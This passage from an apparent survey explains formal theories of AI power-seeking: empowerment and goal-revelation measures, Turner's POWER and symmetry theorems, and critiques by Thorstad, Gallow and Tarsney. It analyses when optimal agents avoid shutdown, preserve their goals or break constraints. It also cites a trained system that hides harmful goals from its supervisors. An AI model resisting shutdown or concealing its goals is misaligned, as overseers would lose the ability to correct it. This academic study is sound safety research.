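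Goal revelation has a different weakness, because it can stay high even when a person can't get what they want. Suppose a person has two possible goals and a device that delivers whichever one they ask for 90% of the time, and otherwise fails in a way that reveals nothing about the goal. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. Then someone rewires the device so that it delivers the goal the person didn't ask for, still failing 10% of the time. Goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the rewiring can identify the goal just as well. But the person's capability for both goals falls from 0.9 to 0, and *B*(*s*) falls from 0.53 bits to 0.

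This problem affects any measure that stays the same when outcomes are reshuffled among goals. The example assumes the person keeps using the device as before. Someone who noticed the swap could regain their capability by asking for the opposite of what they wanted.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a second lower limit on goal revelation for systems in use. It also works when one sequence of states can satisfy several goals. It compares how often people attain their goal with how often a goal picked at random from the list would be satisfied. Suppose there are four goals, people succeed in 80% of sessions, and an average session satisfies one goal. The chance rate is then 25%, and goal revelation is at least 0.96 bits. An organisation could calculate this from its logs if it knew what people were trying to do in each session. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the measure only for monitoring,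 because a system rewarded for a high score would learn to corrupt the measurement.

### How often the measures agree

The toggle board and the rewired device were designed to separate the measures. To see what happens without such a design, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the person had eight actions, and each could lead in one step to any of five outcomes, with random probabilities. The five outcomes were also the goals, and the person always took the action most likely to lead to their goal.

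The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as the theorem predicts. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits, the lower limit *B*(*s*) 0.274 bits and individual power 1.228 bits. Noise in the outcomes caused almost all the uncertainty about the goal that remained after observation. In about a third of states, two or more goals had the same best action, but this accounted for only 0.138 bits on average.

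The researchers then used Kendall's correlation to compare how the measures ranked the 50 states in each environment. This correlation is the share of state pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It averaged 0.75 for empowerment and goal revelation, 0.62 for goal revelation and *B*(*s*), and 0.58 for empowerment and *B*(*s*). A correlation of 0.58 means that two measures rank about 79% of pairs in the same order. *B*(*s*) rises and falls with individual power, so its correlations also apply to individual power.

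The same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and on both goal revelation and *B*(*s*) in 41.8%. Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would share a top state only 2% of the time, so the measures agreed far more often than chance would produce, although Ruiz-Serra and colleagues liken the result to a coin flip. The state with the highest *B*(*s*) was in the top tenth for goal revelation in 88.2% of environments.

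The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation was weaker in larger environments. It fell from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions, and real environments are far larger than both.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues caution that their set-up favours agreement. Every outcome is somebody's possible goal, so nothing resembles the useless switches, and no device delivers the wrong goal. Adding either feature could reduce the corresponding agreement to zero. The environments also last only one step, which removes differences due to the choice of horizon. The correlations are therefore better read as results for favourable conditions than as typical values.

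The paper is a preprint. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that Claude, an AI model, drafted the text, did the derivations and wrote the code under one researcher's direction. They take responsibility for the result, and a reader can check the toggle-board figures by hand.

### From human power to any agent

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measure the power a person keeps when a robot is part of their environment. The proof of the chain requires an agent, human or not, with one of several possible goals, a rule for acting on each goal, and a world that the goal affects only through the agent's actions. The inequalities, the toggle board and the simulation therefore also apply to an AI agent, as long as the environment is fully observable and the agent acts within a fixed number of steps.

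The example of the rewired device applies only if the goals come from outside the agent. Some learning methods have an agent invent its own goals, or skills, by making its behaviours as easy to tell apart as possible. If the labels on those skills are swapped, the agent loses nothing, because it still has the same skills under different names.

People also want different things from the number when it describes an AI agent rather than a person. For a person, a loss of power is a warning sign. For an AI agent under the rule "never enter state C", the designers are concerned with only one of the goals in the sum. Suppose again that the goals at S are O, A, B and C, with no discounting. Removing the arrow from H to C lowers individual power from 2 bits to 1.58, and the agent can no longer break the rule. Individual power falls by the same amount if the arrow from H to A is removed instead, but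 the agent can still enter C.

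## Symmetry theorems: when more options make power-seeking optimal

Empowerment and option counts describe what an agent could do, but whether the agent gains by keeping its options open depends on its reward function. In "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. In many environments, this includes avoiding being switched off.

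### Visit distributions as options

Their options are visit distributions. A policy's visit distribution lists the discounted number of times the agent visits each state, where a visit after *t* steps counts as *γ*^*t*. In the six-state example with *γ* = 0.9, an agent at S has four to choose from:

| Option | S | O | H | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
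| Go to A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to B | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Go to C | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |

The value of an option is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the reward for that state. Two policies with the same visit distribution have the same value under every reward function, so they count as one option. The six policies here therefore give four options.

Some options are not the single best choice under any reward function. Turner and colleagues call these dominated and leave them out of most comparisons. Suppose the agent can move freely among A, B and C. It then has 34 visit distributions from S, including the one produced by alternating between A and B forever. But alternating is never better than going to whichever has the higher reward and staying there. Only the original four options are non-dominated.

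| Version of the example | Ten-step action sequences from S | Visit distributions from S | Non-dominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Agent may also wait at S | 39 | 5 | 5 |
| Two actions at O that do nothing | 515 | 4 | 4 |
| Free movement among A, B and C | 19,684 | 34 | 4 |
| Five standby colours | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Waiting adds only one option because a policy here is a fixed rule, so an agent that waits at S once will wait there forever. Counting this way removes most of the inflation in the route counts, but the five standby colours still count separately.

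### POWER

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, is

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*\*(*s*) is the value of the best policy from *s* under the reward function *R*, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The total would grow without limit as *γ* approaches 1, so the factor in front turns it into an average per step.

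Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent at O collects the reward for O at every later step, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent at H can pick the best of A, B and C. The highest of *n* uniform draws averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so with three options the agent's POWER is 3/4.

Those two values are the same for every *γ*, but POWER at S is 0.71 when *γ* is 0.5 and 0.78 when *γ* is 0.9, and it approaches 4/5 as *γ* approaches 1. H therefore has more POWER than S when *γ* is below about 0.75 and less when *γ* is higher. Like the number of steps in the earlier measures, the discount factor can change the ranking.

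When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent can get from either of two states to the other in one step, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − *γ*. For an agent with *γ* = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. Large differences in POWER for such an agent come from steps it cannot quickly undo.

POWER also assumes that the agent finds the best policy, so it would give a novice with a Rubik's cube the same score as a champion, as best-policy reachability does. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version that uses the best policy the agent knows about. In their example, one branch leads to two outcomes that are easy to find. The other leads to three, but two of them each require one particular action out of 10^(10^10). The second branch has more POWER, yet an agent that has not found the rare actions can achieve more on the first.

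### Comparison with empowerment

An appendix to the paper describes two kinds of case where empowerment, measured by the final state alone, gives strange results. In one, empowerment never converges as the horizon grows. Suppose an agent starts in a corridor and repeatedly enters one of two rooms, returning to the corridor after each visit. After an odd number of steps it can be in either room, so its empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number it is always in the corridor, so its empowerment is 0. With uniform random rewards, its POWER converges to 7/12 as *γ* approaches 1.

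The other kind involves choices along the way. In two example buildings, an agent passes through one of two rooms and then takes one of two exits, where it stays permanently. In the first building, each room has its own exit, so choosing a room also determines the exit. In the second, both rooms lead to both exits, so the agent can choose the room and exit separately. Empowerment from the entrance is 1 bit in both buildings at any horizon. With *γ* = 0.5 and uniform rewards, POWER is 0.62 in the first building and 0.67 in the second.

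Turner and colleagues accept that empowerment over whole trajectories might deal with such cases. It does in the building example, where the whole sequence of states carries 1 bit if each room has its own exit and 2 bits if the choices are separate. They still prefer POWER for Markov decision processes because it is based on the value an optimal agent can obtain.

### What "most reward functions" means

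POWER depends on which rewards we average over. If the reward is certain to be 1 at O and 0 everywhere else, O has a POWER of 1 and H has none. To say that H gives an agent more power than O, we need a claim that does not depend on one choice of rewards.

Turner and colleagues group reward functions into orbits. The orbit of a reward function contains every reward function we can make by permuting its rewards among the states. If six states all have different rewards, the orbit has 720 members. If one state has a reward of 1 and the other five have 0, it has only six members.

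A statement such as "continuing is better than switching off" holds for most reward functions if, in *every* orbit, it is true for at least as many variants as the opposite statement, "switching off is better than continuing". Variants for which the two options are equally good count for neither side. Because the condition must hold in every orbit, no family of reward functions closed under permutation can have more members for which the opposite statement is true. The definition also applies to probability distributions over reward functions, which have orbits too.

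The theorems compare sets of options by relabelling states. One set contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. For example, swapping states O and A turns "stay at O forever" into "stay at A forever".

### The theorems

According to the theorem on POWER, if the options at state *s* contain a copy of the non-dominated options at state *s′*, then *s* has at least as much POWER as *s′* for most distributions of reward, at every discount factor. In the proof, whenever a distribution gives *s′* more POWER, the swapped distribution gives *s* more. Different distributions remain different after the swap, so those that favour *s′* cannot outnumber those that favour *s*.

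The theorem on actions compares two moves from the same state. Suppose the options that begin with move *a* contain a copy of those that begin with move *b*. Then for most reward distributions:

- *a* leads to at least as much POWER as *b*, provided the agent cannot return to its starting state after *b*.
- *a* is at least as likely to be optimal as *b*, provided the agent can reach the states beyond each move only by making that move.

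In one of the paper's examples, a robot is in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase straight away strictly reduces the robot's options, so optimal policies tend not to do it.

A move to a state with more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example with three states, X, Y and Z. The agent can enter X or Y; from X it can stay or go on to Y, and from Y it can stay or go on to Z. X has a POWER of 3/4, since all three states can be reached from it, and Y has a POWER of 2/3. Yet entering X is optimal with probability 1/3 and entering Y with probability 2/3, because an agent whose reward is highest at Y or Z does better to enter Y directly.

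The copy condition is hard to meet. It fails even for the six-state example when *γ* is below 1. An agent that goes to O can stay there from its first step, but one that goes to H has to move on, so no swap can turn one pattern into the other. If the agent could also wait at H, swapping O and H would satisfy the condition, and both theorems would apply at every discount factor.

The theorems do not rank two states when neither state's options contain a copy of the other's. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves a broader limit in a similar framework. If a notion of power makes power a convergent instrumental goal, meaning one that helps with a wide range of final goals, it cannot rank every set of options an agent might face.

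### Average reward and shutdown

The result that covers shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future. Such an agent ignores rewards it collects only on the way, so its options are the long-run shares of time it can spend in each state. From S it has four options: spending all its long-run time at O, A, B or C.

Suppose one set of these long-run options contains a copy of another, and any remaining non-dominated options share no states with either set. Then for most reward functions, an optimal agent can end up in the larger set at least as often as in the smaller. Swapping O and A shows that {A, B, C} contains a copy of {O}, so continuing is better than switching off under most reward functions.

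More generally, an agent that maximises average reward tends not to stay in any one state forever if others are available. It may still pass through that state, as a robot might pause in the middle of a room and then move on. But an agent cannot leave a permanent off state, so it must never enter one if it is to end up elsewhere. Turner and colleagues apply this to a moment in Pac-Man when going left means immediate death and the other directions lead to thousands of long-run options. Most reward functions favour staying alive there, although most of them look nothing like the game's own score.

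Discounting weakens the tendency in the six-state example. With uniform random rewards, the probability that continuing is optimal is 1/2 + *γ*/4. It is 62.5% when *γ* is 0.5 and 72.5% when *γ* is 0.9, and it approaches 75% as *γ* approaches 1.

### The scaling law

"Most" in these theorems can mean as little as half. Turner and colleagues asked whether the incentive would be stronger in an environment with a million suitable swaps than in one with only one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proved that more swaps do give a stronger guarantee.

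Suppose a set of options contains *n* disjoint copies of another set, possibly along with other options, and the swap that produces each copy leaves the other copies in place. Then in every orbit, at least *n* times as many variants strictly favour the larger set as strictly favour the smaller one. The larger set is therefore at least as good in at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of each orbit.

In the six-state example, {A, B, C} contains three copies of {O}, so for an agent that maximises average reward, continuing is at least as good as switching off in at least 3/4 of every orbit. We can prove this case by swapping rewards. Take any reward function that makes O strictly better than A, B and C, such as the one in the first row:

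| Reward function | O | A | B | C | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 | O |
| Swap O and A | 5 | 10 | 2 | 0 | A |
| Swap O and B | 2 | 5 | 10 | 0 | B |
| Swap O and C | 0 | 5 | 2 | 10 | C |

The original reward function favours switching off, and all three variants favour continuing. This gives a ratio of three to one only if no variant appears twice. Two different swaps cannot produce the same variant, because they give the highest reward to different outcomes. The same swap cannot produce one variant from two different originals, because repeating the swap would have to recover both. Each reward function that favours switching off therefore has three variants that favour continuing, and it shares none of them with another original.

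If the six states all have different rewards, continuing is better in 540 variants and O is better in 180. If one state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, continuing is better in three variants, O is better in one, and they tie in the two where the reward is at S or H. Continuing is then at least as good as O in 5/6 of the orbit.

The fraction 3/4 is also the POWER at H under uniform rewards. O's reward is uniform between 0 and 1, so the probability that it falls below any given number in that range is that number. The probability that O loses to the best of A, B and C is then the average of that best reward, which is the POWER at H. Under another reward distribution, the vote would still be 3/4, although POWER would change.

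In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves the law for average-reward agents and finds the same three-quarters figure in the original paper's small environment. He suggests that perhaps only one in a million reward functions over states makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

The proof covers only whole numbers of copies. If there are two ways to be off and three ways to continue, the ways to continue contain only one full copy of the ways to be off, so the proof guarantees that continuing is optimal for at least half of the reward permutations. Turner conjectures that the general law allows fractions, which would raise the guarantee to 3/5 here. For permanent outcomes with different rewards, direct counting already gives 3/5, since each of the five outcomes is the best in a fifth of the permutations.

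### From the ratio to richness

Turner sees the scaling law as beginning to link the richness of an agent's environment to the difficulty of aligning the agent. For optimal policies, the guarantee grows with the ratio of the agent's control if it survives to its control if it dies. If the agent could reach 1,000 permanent outcomes by continuing and only one by switching off, at most one permutation in 1,001 would make switching off strictly better. A designer who wants the agent to accept shutdown then has a smaller share of reward functions that would work. The odds are different for a rule that forbids only C, because C is just one of the outcomes that could have the highest reward.

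The ratio compares two parts of an environment, so it doesn't measure how rich the whole environment is. Suppose we describe the six-state example in finer detail by splitting each permanent outcome into two. There are now two ways to be off and six ways to continue, so the larger set still contains three copies of the smaller, and the guarantee is still 3/4. Turner gives more precise sensors as an example of a change that need not matter. POWER does change, rising from 1/2 to 2/3 on the off side and from 3/4 to 6/7 at H.

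The guarantee also holds if we replace O and each of its copies with identical groups of states, or attach extra states to the larger side. Turner says he has only the start of a theory of which redescriptions preserve the theorems' guarantees.

The invariance fails when the model describes one side in more detail than the other. With five standby colours, there are five ways to be off and three ways to continue. The off side now contains a copy of the other, so at least half of each orbit favours switching off, and exactly 5/8 does if all the rewards differ. POWER's ranking is also reversed, with 5/6 at the off hub and 3/4 at H. But most of these permutations give different rewards to different colours, and few designers would write such a reward function. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* develops a similar example into an objection to the whole style of argument.

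Under the scaling law, shutdown is optimal for a smaller share of permutations as the number of outcomes available by continuing grows relative to the number available by switching off. This result applies to a description that treats every outcome as equally eligible for reward. It is a narrower claim than "richer environments make alignment harder".

### Conditions

The theorems described so far apply to optimal policies. Turner reports that he can extend them to policies within some margin of the optimum, but the margin may be extremely small. Turner and Tadepalli extend the results to other decision-making procedures that are "retargetable", meaning that changing a parameter can redirect them from one outcome to another.

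The 2021 theorems also require a finite environment that the agent can fully observe. Most real tasks are only partly observable. Turner and Tadepalli's general counting argument does not need a finite environment, but they did not see how to apply it to partly observable environments with infinitely many states.

The theorems require the environment to have certain symmetries, which small irregularities can break. Suppose an agent that tries to go from H to A ends up at B 1% of the time. No swap of states turns "always at O" into "99% at A, 1% at B", so {O} now has two copies instead of three, and the guarantee drops from 3/4 to 2/3. If the moves to B and C are unreliable in the same way, {O} has no copies and the theorem guarantees nothing. Yet with uniform random rewards, the probability that continuing is optimal hardly changes in either case. Turner expects the theorems to hold approximately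 in environments with nearly the right symmetries.

Finally, the vote assumes that we can permute rewards freely, but designers usually build a reward function from a few features. Permuting the rewards of individual states may produce functions that those features can't express. The difference can be very large, as in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. Turner and Tadepalli find that if the reward can be any function of the screen after 1,000 steps, the guarantee for leaving the first room depends on the ratio of screens available outside the room to those available inside, which is huge.

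Turner also considers a reward that depends only on how many keys, swords, torches and amulets the player is carrying at the end. The player can find a key in the first room but has to leave to get any of the other three. Permuting the weights on the four kinds of item gives a ratio of three, so the guarantee for an optimal player is 3/4. Only the set of reward functions differs between the two analyses of the game.

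Even when every permutation of a reward function is expressible, counting them all equally does not predict how often power-seeking will be optimal in practice. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to specify one that does not encourage the agent to seek power in harmful ways.

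## Whether the symmetry theorems describe trained agents

The symmetry theorems count over permuted reward functions, but a trained agent gets its goals, if it has any, from training. We can use such a count to predict what the agent will do only if we add a claim about how training selects goals. Turner and colleagues left that claim to later work. Two follow-up papers have tried to supply it, and several philosophers doubt that anyone can do so by counting.

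### Retargetable decision rules

Turner and Tadepalli began by dropping the assumption that the agent is optimal. They consider any decision rule that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and returns the probability that the agent ends up in a given set of outcomes. The rule is *retargetable* from a small set to a large one if some permutation turns every parameter that favours the small set into one that favours the large set. It is retargetable *n* times over if we can find *n* permutations that meet three conditions:

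1. Each permutation turns any parameter that favours the small set into one that favours the large set.
2. The permuted parameters are still among those under consideration.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, whichever originals they start from.

The swapping argument behind the scaling law then gives the same *n*-to-one ratio in every orbit and does not require the agent to choose the best outcome.

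In their illustration, Pac-Man can be killed by a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. The table shows how many of the six favour survival, favour neither and favour death. It then shows the same calculation for the six-state example, where there are 24 ways to assign rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0 to O, A, B and C.

| How the agent chooses | Pac-Man: survive / tie / die | Six states: continue / tie / switch off |
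|---|---|---|
| Highest utility (optimal) | 4 / 0 / 2 | 18 / 0 / 6 |
| Lowest utility (anti-optimal) | 4 / 0 / 2 | 18 / 0 / 6 |
| Boltzmann: probability rises exponentially with utility | 4 / 0 / 2 | 18 / 0 / 6 |
| Satisficing: at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 / 4 / 0 | 12 / 12 / 0 |
| At random among all outcomes | 6 / 0 / 0 | 24 / 0 / 0 |

Turner and Tadepalli claim in their caption that two-thirds of the permutations favour survival under each of the first four rules. For the satisficer, however, only a third of the permutations favour survival in their entries, and the rest are ties. The theorem still holds because the satisficer never favours death.

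The last row comes from their discussion of random choice and shows how little the theorem assumes. An agent that picks outcomes at random has no goals and gains nothing by surviving, yet it continues three-quarters of the time in the six-state example because continuing leads to three of the four outcomes. The theorem does not apply to a rule that always picks the ghost, whatever the parameter, because that rule is not retargetable.

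The theorem's prediction also depends on whether the parameter redirects the agent's moves or its final outcomes. Suppose four of the five possible first moves in Montezuma's Revenge were fatal. A rule that is retargetable over moves would usually pick a fatal one, since there are more of those, but a rule that is retargetable over final outcomes would usually pick the safe move, since more outcomes can be reached through it. So the theorem predicts survival only for agents that choose by long-term results, which an agent that has merely learned habits may not do.

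A training method can be treated as a decision rule that takes a reward function as its parameter and produces a trained policy. Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training methods are more retargetable because they explore more. DQN, an early deep-learning method, never gets out of the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no reward for collecting items can make it train a player that leaves. A method that can explore three more rooms will find a sword. If it trains a player to stay in the first room for the key, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword makes it train one that leaves. Turner and Tadepalli prove retargetability for a simple learner that tries the five possible first moves and settles on the best. For advanced systems, they only speculate that different rewards would instil different internal goals.

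Turner has since warned that both papers treat reward as the thing a trained system pursues, the first much more strongly than the second. Reward is a signal that adjusts the network during training. The network may end up pursuing something else, or nothing in particular. If so, permuting the rewards used in training need not permute the agent's goals in the same way.

### Goals compatible with training

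Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that the agent learns its own reward function as its goal. This function may differ from the training reward, but it must make everything the agent did in training optimal. The reward functions that meet this condition form the *training-compatible goal set*.

Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The agent's behaviour in training therefore fit two goals, "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

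The theorem concerns an agent that enters a state it never visited in training and cannot return to any state it did visit. One action in the new state shuts the agent down. Krakovna and Kramar argue that permuting the rewards of unvisited states leaves the training behaviour optimal, so the permuted goals stay in the compatible set. This seems to require that the agent could not have reached those states during training, since a high enough reward there would have changed the optimal behaviour. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can revisit forever turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours avoiding it. With *n* such states and a patient enough agent, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, ignoring ties.

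Suppose an agent trained elsewhere arrives at S in the six-state example. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, a shutdown state gives its reward only once, so we have to change O to match. If *γ* is above 1/2, A, B and C all qualify, and the guarantee is 3/4. The actual share can be far higher. With *γ* = 0.9 and independent rewards, uniform between 0 and 1, switching off is optimal for only 1 goal in 14,580. But if the rewards are uniform between −1 and 0, switching off is optimal for about 95% of goals, because an agent that keeps running loses something at every step. Krakovna and Kramar rule this case out by assuming no reward is negative, and the direction of the result depends on that assumption.

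They also assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. CoinRun is evidence against this. A compatible goal picked at random would give unrelated rewards to the screens the agent had not seen, so on a new level the agent would probably head for an arbitrary spot. The real agent headed for the end, so training had apparently favoured a simple goal that carried over to new levels. Krakovna and Kramar list random selection among the assumptions they would like future work to relax.

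The result also doesn't cover choices that the agent has practised. If a patient agent had learned in training to go from S to O, every compatible goal would make O at least as good as the alternatives, so the agent would have no tendency to avoid shutdown there.

### Dreamland

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks whether these theorems support the fear that many kinds of intelligent agent would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He first objects that the theorems establish something weaker, because an agent has power in Turner and colleagues' sense if it is well placed to achieve its goals, which could include saving the whales. Turner and colleagues only conjecture the further step, that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a related point about degree,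 that a country can seek power without destroying all its competitors.

Thorstad uses his Dreamland example to challenge the option counting itself. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states, in which the agent can move from any state to any other but can never leave. Each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

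The five standby colours did the same thing on a small scale by making it optimal to switch off for 5/8 of random rewards. With *m* ways to be off and three ways to continue, the share is *m*/(*m* + 3), so a designer could raise it to 97% by adding 97 harmless off-states.

Thorstad says a defender of the theorems has to choose between two replies. If agents would tend to enter Dreamland, we can easily fix the danger by telling them about Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that all the dreams are much alike and value them alike, we cannot infer that it will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is one state among many.

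The second reply can work if the defender counts only outcomes that the agent's goals distinguish. Building more states does not give an agent goals that distinguish one sheep from another, and an agent whose goals concern keys and swords would treat the whole of Dreamland as a single outcome. Turner and Tadepalli already count this way when they analyze Montezuma's Revenge by items collected. But we then have to know what sort of thing the goals are about before we can count. The defender therefore concedes much of what Thorstad wants, since he concludes that arguments of this kind need more substantive assumptions about the agents and their training.

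### Values the agent could have had

Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts only on the values it has. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will choose shutdown, even though most permutations of those values would make it avoid shutdown. The permutations are relevant only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

Thorstad thinks we have no reason to assume that the symmetry theorems describe trained agents. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could have these values swapped, but Thorstad's good values are not a matter of luck. If we add blackmailing and murdering her to his options, a crime ranks highest under most permutations of the values, yet he is hardly any more likely to commit one. He expects a superintelligent agent with a good capacity for moral learning and reasonable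 training data to be similar.

As evidence, he notes that the well-known cases of agents learning the wrong goal mostly involve very simple systems, such as one that learned to hoard keys when it was supposed to open chests. He also told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave moral reasons. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do if it had the means, but this one does show that the model could supply moral limits that the instruction left out.

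The best reply starts from Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, which is about choices that training never covered. How to treat an old lady at a crossing, by contrast, is a familiar choice that an upbringing covers thoroughly. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training does not constrain the agent's values in the choices it never covered, while Thorstad assumes that good values will mostly carry over. CoinRun falls between these assumptions, because the agent's goal carried over in a sensible form but was still the wrong one.

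*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) goes further and argues that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. A system with harmful goals would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. The high rewards it earned would then strengthen the harmful goals that motivated this behaviour. If this is right, good conduct in training is weaker evidence of an agent's values than Thorstad supposes. But the mechanism preserves harmful goals that already exist, so we need another argument to show that they would arise.

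### Random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants the randomness that Thorstad disputes, and finds that little follows from it. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we know nothing about. Each possible outcome for the world satisfies her to some degree. Gallow samples these degrees independently from distributions that are symmetric about the same mean. He uses a deliberately weak definition of convergence, under which an act is convergent if Sia has a better than 1/*n* chance of choosing it from *n* available acts.

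In a one-off choice between two acts with different consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, even if the choice is between dancing the Macarena and seizing resources. When there are more than two acts, and the degrees of satisfaction follow a normal distribution, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts with predictable results. The value of an act with unpredictable results is an average over many possible worlds, so it tends to lie near the middle and is seldom the highest. Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources makes results more predictable, and improving her own mind may well make them less predictable, because Sia cannot foresee what a cleverer version of herself would choose.

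One of the two further biases he finds in sequential decisions is towards Sia keeping her present desires. Suppose she can keep them and then pick *a* or *b*, or adopt new desires that would lead her to pick *a*. Keeping them gives her the better of two outcomes, while changing them gives her only one. If all three outcomes have independent values from the same distribution, keeping her desires is best two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* contests even this bias, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

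The other bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. In Gallow's example, Sia is offered a different prize every day, and the game ends when she takes one. If the values of 100 prizes are drawn independently from the same distribution, waiting on the first day is best with probability 99%. The same calculation gives 3/4 for continuing from S in the six-state example, so Gallow agrees with the theorems about that case. But he denies that this is a bias towards power or survival.

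His counterexample is Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play with a 1-in-6 chance of dying. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. More plans begin with playing than with stopping, so random desires usually favour playing at least once. Like Dreamland, this result depends on a fine description of outcomes, in which surviving after one round and surviving after two are unrelated. But a coarser description doesn't favour self-preservation either. If Sia cares only about whether she lives, half of her possible desires favour life and the safe option, and the other half favour death and playing on. Survival has an advantage in the six-state example because staying on gives the agent access to three outcomes.

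Gallow also objects to inferring what an agent will pursue from what would be useful to it. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. To predict what Sia will pursue, we have to know her alternatives and what she would have to give up for each.

### Priors over goals

Christian Tarsney gives a partial defence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which replies to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. His agent moves through a finite decision tree and cares about where it ends up, so he need not assume that it collects a reward at every step. He assigns probabilities to its possible utility functions so that every permutation of a function is as likely as the original, and every region of possible functions has positive probability. He concludes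 that power is a convergent goal, but perhaps of limited predictive use, because ranking options by power leaves some unranked. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

We can see why by adding an arrow from H to O. Every final outcome can then be reached from H, so a patient agent loses nothing by going there, whatever its rewards. This conclusion does not depend on a count, so neither Dreamland nor the objection from permuted values affects it. But it is weak, because an agent that ranks O highest can either switch off at once or go through H first, and the argument gives no reason to prefer the longer route.

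For anything stronger, Tarsney needs the equal treatment of permutations, which he justifies as an expression of ignorance about the agent's final goals. People who have trained an agent are not wholly ignorant of its goals. Suppose training makes O the agent's best outcome with probability *p*, and otherwise leaves it with random rewards. If it can reach *n* outcomes by continuing, the probability that it avoids O is

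(1 − *p*) × *n*/(*n* + 1).

| | *n* = 3 | *n* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0 | 75% | 99.9% |
| *p* = 0.9 | 7.5% | 9.99% |
| *p* = 0.99 | 0.75% | 0.999% |

The symmetry theorems supply the second factor, and the objections above are mostly about the first. In this model, raising the number of outcomes from three to any larger number increases the risk by at most a third, while the quality of training can change the risk by a factor of a hundred.

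The model treats *p* as fixed, but *p* may fall as *n* grows, because a richer environment is more likely to contain situations unlike those in training, where the intended goal may not carry over. If so, richness could matter a great deal, but the theorems do not determine how fast *p* would fall.

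## Which quantities decide whether a constraint holds

Adding options to an environment can make one constraint more reliable and another less so. In the six-state example, if rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, there is a 1/4 probability that a patient agent prefers to break the exclusion constraint, "never enter state C", and a 3/4 probability that it prefers to disobey an order to switch off.

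If we add 97 harmless outcomes that the agent can enter from H and never leave, there are 101 outcomes in all. The probability that C is best falls to 1/101, and the probability that something other than O is best rises to 100/101, as we would expect from the scaling law. In general, if a constraint forbids *f* of *N* outcomes, the agent favours a breach with probability *f*/*N*. As *N* grows, this fraction shrinks for an exclusion constraint, because it forbids a fixed set of outcomes, but approaches 1 for a confinement constraint, because it permits only a fixed set.

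The result for exclusion depends on the new outcomes being harmless. Suppose 24 of the 97 new outcomes are as bad as C, but the rule still names only C. The agent then favours breaking the rule with probability 1/101, but its best outcome is harmful with probability 25/101, almost the same as the original 1/4. The rule holds more often only because it now covers one of the 25 harmful outcomes.

People also tend to forbid things that an agent has some reason to do. Shops have rules against taking money from the till because money is useful for almost anything. To model this, let the reward of C, the forbidden outcome, be the highest of 100 draws, while every other outcome gets a single draw. C is then best 97% of the time against three other outcomes and 50% of the time against a hundred. Extra options still make the agent less likely to prefer C, but it needs a great many of them before it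 is unlikely to break the rule.

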